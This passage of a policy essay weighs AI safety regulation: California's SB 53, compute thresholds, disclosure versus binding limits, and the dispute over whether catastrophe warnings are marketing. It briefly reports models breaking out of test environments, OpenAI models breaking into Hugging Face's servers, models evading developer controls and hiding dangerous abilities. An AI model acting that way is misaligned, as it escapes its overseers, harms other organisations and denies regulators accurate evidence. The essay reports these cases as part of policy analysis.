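Once a legislature requires safety frameworks, officials must still decide which companies the law should cover, how much a framework has to specify, and which incident reports need attention first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. If the state accepts vague frameworks in the first year, companies will have little reason to write better ones later.

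The Carnegie report supports SB 53 as a first step but identifies three weaknesses. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, it needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it needs to prepare for recursive self-improvement. The law's narrow definition of an incident makes the reporting problem urgent. Preparing for recursive self-improvement is harder, because most of what the public would want to know about automated AI research concerns models in internal use, and SB 53 sends that information to the state as confidential summaries.

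Independent experts may also be hard to find. The jobs that some of the report's own contributors now hold suggest that companies, regulators and auditors all recruit from the same small group. One of its writers works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on transparency proposals and advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, and a regulator benefits from employing people who have studied the law closely.

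### The trouble with counting computation

The American laws use training computation because it is a single number that a company knows before it releases a model, and because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Biden's officials chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

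机器之心 reported that in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many had used considerably fewer. The forum writer backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had confirmed its figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the company's count and the law's cover roughly the same training.

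If SB 53 applies as written, Anthropic had no duty under it to publish a transparency report for most of its 2026 models or to report incidents involving them. It publishes system cards for its leading models anyway. The company probably remains covered by the law, since it only needs to have trained or begun training one model above the compute threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that McCandlish's statement was about "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. A newer rival that built an equally dangerous model with less compute might never meet the law's definition of a frontier developer.

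Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the law covers, because coverage can depend on how much computation a model needed, and companies seldom publish that figure. McCandlish said in the same post that people often overestimated it for Anthropic's models. Working without most of the real figures, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

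The threshold could also cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of them presumably well behind the frontier by then. The center also notes that a small, cheap model can behave much like a large one if a developer trains it on the large one's outputs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of their computation after training, and the law does not count that computation.

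Lowering the training-compute threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but also many others. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, but developers can argue that a model above it is less capable than the most advanced ones, and officials can designate a smaller model as dangerous. This is more flexible, but officials need the expertise to judge each case. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have federal experts define frontier models by their abilities and update the definition regularly. But someone has to test a model to discover its abilities, and at present that is usually the developer. A simpler fix would be to apply the duties to every model above a modest size that a covered company builds, so that a large developer could not escape the law by training its models with less compute.

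### Which developers support a law

OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. When the EU finished its Code of Practice in 2025, Meta refused to sign it, complaining that the code went beyond the AI Act.

Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of disclosure laws among the leading developers. In July 2025 it published a transparency proposal for legislators that would apply only to the largest developers. That September it endorsed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 went further by proposing to give a government agency the authority to act.

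A developer can support a disclosure law without supporting a strict one. CSIS found Anthropic's 2025 proposal among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared, and was surprised that the proposal omitted measures to protect model weights from theft. A company that already publishes long system cards and risk reports would find such a law easy to follow, while rivals that publish less would have more to do. That is a reason to look closely at what Anthropic leaves out of its proposals, but it doesn't make them wrong. The June framework would have required more of Anthropic than any state does.

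### Burden, free speech and a patchwork of laws

Many opponents think these laws will slow American AI for little benefit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN reported. The Center for Data Innovation warns of a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

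The revenue threshold addresses much of this objection. Even if a start-up trained a frontier model, it would have to publish little more than a fact sheet. The companies with heavier duties are among the richest in the world, and they can reuse documents they mostly produce already. The objection is stronger against the audits in Illinois, which will take up senior researchers' time and may be expensive. It would also become stronger if states kept adding reports that nobody read.

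Companies could also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might say that assessing whether its product could kill 50 people is equally a matter of opinion.

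Courts give governments more latitude to require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell than to compel other speech. The date of an incident or the result of a test looks like a plain fact, while an overall judgement that a model's risk is "low" does not. SB 53 lowers the legal risk by letting each company set its own danger thresholds and explain them in its own words. A law that dictated how developers must describe the danger would be easier to challenge, so legislators may be limited in how far they can standardise risk reports.

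The objection with the most political support is that 50 states could pass 50 different laws. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls this fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* urged Congress to set a national policy before states imported European-style rules. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states may only police harmful uses within their borders, because the Constitution bars states from burdening interstate commerce excessively. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

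The frontier laws have so far grown more alike. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and Illinois adopted the same definition. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, found a growing consensus in state AI laws more generally, based on those passed between 2023 and 2025, before Illinois acted. The remaining differences are manageable, since a developer could satisfy all three states by reporting incidents within New York's 72 hours, protecting whistleblowers everywhere and hiring the assessor that Illinois requires. They would become a serious problem if one state required something that another prohibited.

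Almost everyone in this argument would prefer one good federal law, but they disagree about what states should do until Congress passes one. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Lawfare argued in reply to critics of the RAISE Act that if careful state laws fail, the likely result is worse law or none at all. Congress might well legislate in a hurry after a disaster, with no experience from the states to draw on. The House draft of the Great American AI Act offers a less hurried way to set a national standard, but it keeps the 10^26 threshold, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

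## The view that disclosure is no substitute for binding limits

Even if a federal disclosure law covered every dangerous model and auditors confirmed that every report was accurate, a developer could still go ahead with whatever it had reported. Under SB 53, a company could truthfully publish that its new model might help someone kill thousands of people and then release it, provided its own safety framework allowed the release.

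People who want binding limits consider this a basic flaw in relying on disclosure. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate that transparency would keep falling short unless Congress paired it with mandatory standards, and that the government, not the companies, should write those standards. Public Citizen, one of the 20, has since sued several developers to stop them building more advanced models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants companies to tell the public about AGI, also signed, so he evidently doesn't think telling the public is enough.

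### How disclosure is supposed to work

Governments have used disclosure to regulate many other industries, with mixed results. Examples include company accounts, nutritional labels and school report cards. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed 18 disclosure policies and found that such policies often fail or even backfire because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who are meant to use it.

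The Transparency Policy Project at Harvard describes successful disclosure as an "action cycle" in which people understand newly published information and change what they do. The company then changes its own behaviour to win them back. Weil and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, compared eight American systems and concluded that disclosure works only when the public and companies both make the information part of their everyday decisions.

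*What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) opens with restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, an example of how simply disclosure can work. Restaurants there display a letter grade from the health inspector. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, understand it immediately and can eat elsewhere. An owner who loses customers over a poor grade knows the reason.

The cycle works only if all four steps do. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the cycle would work only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). That may be good enough for restaurants, since inspectors come back and an owner who ignores one bad grade can get another.

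### Where the cycle breaks for catastrophic risk

Publication may come too late, since a model could escape its developer's control while only the developer's own staff are using it.

The evidence is harder to understand than a letter grade. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticises the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, people able and willing to find fault with it. For a frontier model, that audience is small, and many of its members work for developers. Experts also haven't agreed on the level at which a test result becomes unacceptable, whereas doctors roughly agree on how much salt in food is too much.

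People who understand the danger may still have no way to act on it. Diners can avoid an unsafe restaurant by eating elsewhere, but cancelling a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT does not protect anyone from a pandemic that a model helped to start. Most of the people at risk aren't customers, so they can't put pressure on the company by leaving. They have to act through a government, and a government without the legal power to stop a model can only ask the company to wait.

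The company may also respond badly or not at all. The action cycle relies on competition. A restaurant, for example, cleans its kitchen to keep its customers. But an AI developer that slows down to make its model safer may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Disclosure systems also tend to improve only after a scandal exposes a gap and legislators close it. That is a terrible way to manage a risk that could kill millions of people the first time the system fails.

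Some opponents of regulation also doubt that disclosure works. *Imposing mandatory disclosure policies on businesses is a popular tool*, from the free-market think tank R Street, cites research that people nearly always ignore mandated disclosures, and uses it to argue against requiring businesses to make them. Evidence that disclosure fails therefore does not by itself support stricter rules.

The legal article *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* replies to such critics that a disclosure rule should be judged against its aim. A rule meant to help shoppers choose fails if they don't read the information, but one meant to make companies behave better might still succeed, because a company may fix a fault to avoid having to report it. This incentive probably works on AI developers when the fix is cheap, such as closing a gap in their monitoring, but it is much less likely to make a company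 give up its best model.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a company a financial reason to act on what it knows, whether or not the public finds out. Americans chose it more often than any other safeguard in Anthropic's survey. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) describes a 2025 Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and state and federal attorneys general sue the companies responsible. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat later floated a draft to make such lawsuits easier.

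Commenting on a blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. But the blueprint includes liability only as a principle, and someone would still have to turn it into a standard courts could apply.

Liability works best for harms that a company could pay for and survive. A company can't lose more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A severe enough catastrophe would also leave no courts to award damages.

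### Powers to stop a model

Several members of Congress therefore want the government to have the power to intervene before the harm happens. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators did not expect any of the bills to advance, Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

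*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, more detailed proposals that were before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

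All four combine ways of finding out about a danger with ways of stopping it:

| Proposal | How the government would learn of a danger | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; published safety frameworks; incident reports | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
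| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, who must report an imminent danger within 72 hours | Block a model only if the risk is foreseeable, imminent and above a set threshold |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until it gets approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of casualties or damage above the same thresholds as in SB 53 to block a release. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If evaluators suspected that a model was hiding dangerous abilities but could not prove it, the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's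 draft would probably allow its release.

If an approval rule applies only to release, a developer could keep using an unapproved model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external use. This would take a lot of skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with new models.

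The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the resources they use to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

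Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

A halt would avoid some of these delays, since no one would have to rule on each new model. But it would require a way to check that nobody was training a model in secret, and probably an agreement with China. Emergency shutdowns are easier to enact but may come too late, because an order to a company cannot recall stolen copies of a model.

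### Did disclosure laws displace stronger ones?

Some supporters of limits think that disclosure laws have taken the place of stronger ones. Their best example is California, where SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. SB 53, which followed its veto, contains none of these provisions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The Carnegie Endowment found that bills in New York and Michigan had also moved away from liability and towards transparency.

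The order of events doesn't quite support this argument. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so California's choice in 2025 may have been between a disclosure law and nothing. SB 53 also did not end legislators' interest in regulating AI. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that on the first day of the new session in December, legislators introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of developers.

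A weak federal law would be a greater threat, because Congress can stop states from passing stronger ones. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

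Anthropic's draft would override some stronger state laws, whereas by December none of the three main bills would have done so. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could forestall stronger regulation later and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

### Evidence first, or limits first?

Defenders of disclosure reply that legislators can't set sensible limits without evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that favours licensing private verifiers, points out that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Experts can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A regulator that had to approve models today would guess or copy the developers' own tests.

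The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act follows this reasoning. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

Disclosure can also build support for limits. Bullock dates a shift in the AI debate, including among Trump administration officials, to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. When three members of Congress published their outline of the SAFE AI Act, one of them complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She knew this largely because OpenAI and Anthropic had said so. In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford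 to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), and by December he was proposing that models should need approval.

That is good evidence that disclosure can prompt politicians to act, but none of these bills has become law. Supporters of limits can also argue that if no test can show whether a model is safe, that is a reason not to release it. Some limits also need less evidence than others. For example, a cap on the resources used in a training run doesn't depend on predicting exactly what the model will do.

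Congress could start with both disclosure and binding limits. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and give Congress the results. Developers could not sell a system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Within 360 days, Congress would also receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that even nationalisation would be an option for preventing or managing superintelligence.

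Disclosure and binding limits depend on each other, since any power to stop a model requires knowing about the danger. But they can also conflict, because a company that expects an alarming test result to block a release has a reason to test less or to describe the result mildly. Government evaluators working inside the company would reduce this problem, since they could check for themselves. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If developers could also choose their evaluators, lenient ones would probably get more work.

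## The view that public warnings of catastrophe are marketing or do harm

People who want disclosure or binding limits mostly take developers' warnings seriously. Many critics don't, but they disagree about what is wrong with the warnings. Some think a company that says its product could kill everyone is advertising the product's power. Others think such talk draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Investors and their political allies complain that it frightens the public and damages the industry. Many of the other critics, unlike the investors, want more discussion of danger, but of different dangers.

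### Warnings as advertising

Developers have spent enormous sums on a technology whose profits are still speculative. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the spending will pay off only if people let AI into every part of their lives, which they will do only if it seems powerful enough. In Serazio's view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Even if the danger is real, a warning about it can still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

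Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Its author, Richard Seymour, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction in September, believe what they say. He thinks the danger also gives companies their reason to build AI, because they can say someone worse would otherwise build it first.

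Seymour also thinks that the feared catastrophe rests on a confusion. In this view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and a researcher who says that a model "wants" something is only describing a regular pattern in its output. People who fear a takeover treat that pattern as a real cause, which could lead the model to protect itself or gather resources. This is a serious objection to some accounts of how a model might turn against people. It matters less for incidents that have already happened, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers whether or not they wanted anything, and it doesn't bear on the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon.

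Other critics suspect the companies want to shape regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture here means persuading the government to adopt rules that only the company asking for them can easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm owns a stake in it.

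It is hard to show that fear has brought in money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that fear attracts investors because it implies that only a few companies can build AI safely, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. But investors had a plainer reason to buy, which was Anthropic's growth. Its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Corporate customers may also like the warnings because they make Anthropic seem careful, which is a different selling point from the power of its AI.

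The stock market offered a rough test on Monday, September 14, 2026. Over the weekend, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. AI stocks then fell worldwide, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers need, lost more than 3%. But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg explained in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) that investors had begun picking out companies that could profit from spending less on AI.

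The warnings did not attract money to the industry as a whole that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that rising oil prices and expectations of higher interest rates were also pushing share prices down, so the warnings may not explain all of the fall. Investors may also have been reacting to the prospect of a slowdown rather than the danger itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that gave the warnings, had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the day's prices cannot show whether the warnings benefited them.

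### Attention to present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have found a new way to avoid regulation, which is to talk about enormous future dangers. In this view, such talk makes present dangers look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. American cigarette executives took a different approach in December 1953, when they responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by deciding to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Other industries later copied them. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe, even though it really could cause one.

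Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, argues mainly from timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, some technology executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful models, but none of them observed one. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

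Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also argues that the executives' warnings in September 2026 distract from harms AI is already doing. The warnings came as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI. Lennard thinks it is a waste of time to guess whether the executives are sincere, because the distraction benefits them either way. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) says the environmental damage AI companies do is a greater threat than rogue AI.

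In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

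The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The second experiment gave the sceptics some support, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

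This is good evidence against the idea that a scary headline pushes other worries out of people's minds, but it can't show what months of such headlines would do. It also doesn't test Kayser-Bril's main claim, which is about politicians. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a parliament has limited time to write laws, and a company might benefit if legislators spent that time on distant dangers. Testing the claim would require comparing what legislators worked on before and after the warnings, and allowing for other changes. Kayser-Bril shows that the debate changed after the warnings, but the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier could also have changed it.

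### Which dangers move people

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that talking about it is a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

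Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

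The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks the messages but cannot show how many people would sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The survey took place nine months before OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, a disclosure that may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

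If the ranking is right, warnings of extinction make a poor distraction, because most people find other dangers more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, want to use concern about those other dangers to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, anger over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

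### Frightening the customers

Sacks has also accused AI executives of "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Several chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei in August 2026 for making the public more hostile to AI, and feared that this hostility, which has contributed to opposition to data centres, would hurt the companies and cause America to lose its lead in the technology. Baker wanted Amodei to present a more positive image.

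This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear sells, though both could be true, since a warning might impress investors and put off parents. But the complaint assumes that the public is wrong to be afraid. If the danger is real, people who oppose faster development are responding sensibly to it, and a company's lost sales don't justify withholding warnings from them.

Airlines offer a model for talking less about danger. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, which might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security in response to threats of hijacking and bombing. In December 1988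 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The security expert Glen Winn said the disaster finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake, because a company that keeps talking about safety makes people think of danger. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino grants that talking about safety reassures engineers, investors and corporate buyers, but argues that it makes everyone else fear the whole industry.

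This is plausible as advice about advertising, though Gioino has no evidence that the advertisement changed anyone's opinion. It is less convincing as advice about warnings. Pan Am told customers they were safe while the threats against it were growing, so its story is at least as much a case against false reassurance. And although airlines stopped mentioning danger in their advertisements, they still had to brief passengers, regulators still inspected their aircraft, and investigators still published the causes of crashes. Passengers did not need candid advertisements because regulators and investigators had the power to find out about the dangers.

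Airlines are subject to a strong system of outside inspection, but for most catastrophic risks from AI, nobody outside the companies yet has comparable power. If Amodei really thinks his product could cause a catastrophe, the airlines' silence would be a bad example to follow until AI has an equally strong system.

### Amodei's reply and the dates of the polls

Amodei answered Baker in a post on X on August 15, 2026. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but denied that warnings of risk from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said people had suspected companies, governments and the technology industry for decades of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He argued that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would not help, because most people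 would think it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that until then he planned to be honest about the risks, which he thought was no worse for public trust than ignoring them and might be better.

The dates of the polls partly support him. AI leaders signed the extinction statement in May 2023, yet Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose over the next two years. That trust has since fallen, but Gioino was already citing the decline in August 2026, so the warnings of that September can't have caused it. Pew's measure of confidence in AI companies was the same in February 2026 as in August 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people worried about losing control of AI stayed around 60% in various polls between 2023 and 2025, despite the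 publicity.

If warnings of extinction were the main cause of distrust, these figures should have changed more, and in a different order. But decades-old suspicion doesn't explain why Gallup's figure rose and then fell either, so something more recent must have changed people's minds. Warnings about jobs are a more likely cause than warnings about extinction, since jobs were the theme that moved people most in the message test, and Amodei has often warned about jobs too. No poll has separated the effect of job warnings from that of layoffs, data centres or people's own experience of AI.

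### Telling a sincere warning from a sales pitch

Outsiders can look at what an executive gives up to help judge whether the executive believes a warning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how policymakers can judge intentions in AI through costly signals, which are actions that demand too great a sacrifice from someone who doesn't mean them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests a related test: how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it implies. An executive who talks about extinction in an interview gives up almost nothing and may even attract customers. An executive who signs a letter in favour of a moratorium but carries on building gives up just as little.

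Holding back a product is more convincing than a public warning. Anthropic delayed releasing Claude until another company had put out a similar product, and it never put Mythos Preview on general sale. But the second decision is hard to interpret. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic gave partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft $100 million in credits to use the model. Anthropic lost sales, but it also introduced its best product to some of the world's richest companies while the press reported that the model was too dangerous for anyone else.

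OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in had less obvious promotional value. Kahn reports that the company paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added new controls. Losing training time sets a company back in a race. But the delay was short, since OpenAI began training a more powerful model on August 28.

If the warnings were hype, executives would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon described the reverse in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. He is only one witness, but he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving, which makes it harder to dismiss his account as marketing.

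The history of these warnings offers evidence both for and against the view that they are marketing. People around OpenAI were warning about extinction when they founded it in 2015, long before it had a product to sell, though they also used the danger to justify founding it. More recently, Ma notes, Amodei and Altman have both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. They would be unlikely to do that if they thought fear attracted investors. But unless they have changed their minds, it also suggests that they adjust their public statements to suit their business.

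An executive's support for rules that would bind his own company is even better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. He points out that SB 53, California's disclosure law, exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and that Anthropic wants stricter tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. This is a strong answer to Sacks, because a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask the government to exempt them.

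Anthropic's support for regulation is less convincing to people who think the company wants mild rules. SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, so the company gave up little by supporting it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some stronger state laws, and Amodei also supports testing models with openly released weights as they approach the frontier, which would burden some of Anthropic's cheaper competitors. Anthropic risked more with its June 2026 proposal to give a government agency authority over developers. It would be more convincing still if it backed a law that could stop its own next model when the evidence was unclear.

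A speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true. The better complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, is about evidence. Coxon gave few details of how AI would wipe out humanity, and journalists repeated Hubinger's 10% without asking how he had arrived at it. Repeated alarms of this kind leave people unsure what to believe. Jones also says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic withheld much of the basis for the estimate, so outsiders still can't check it.

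## The view that some risk information should stay secret

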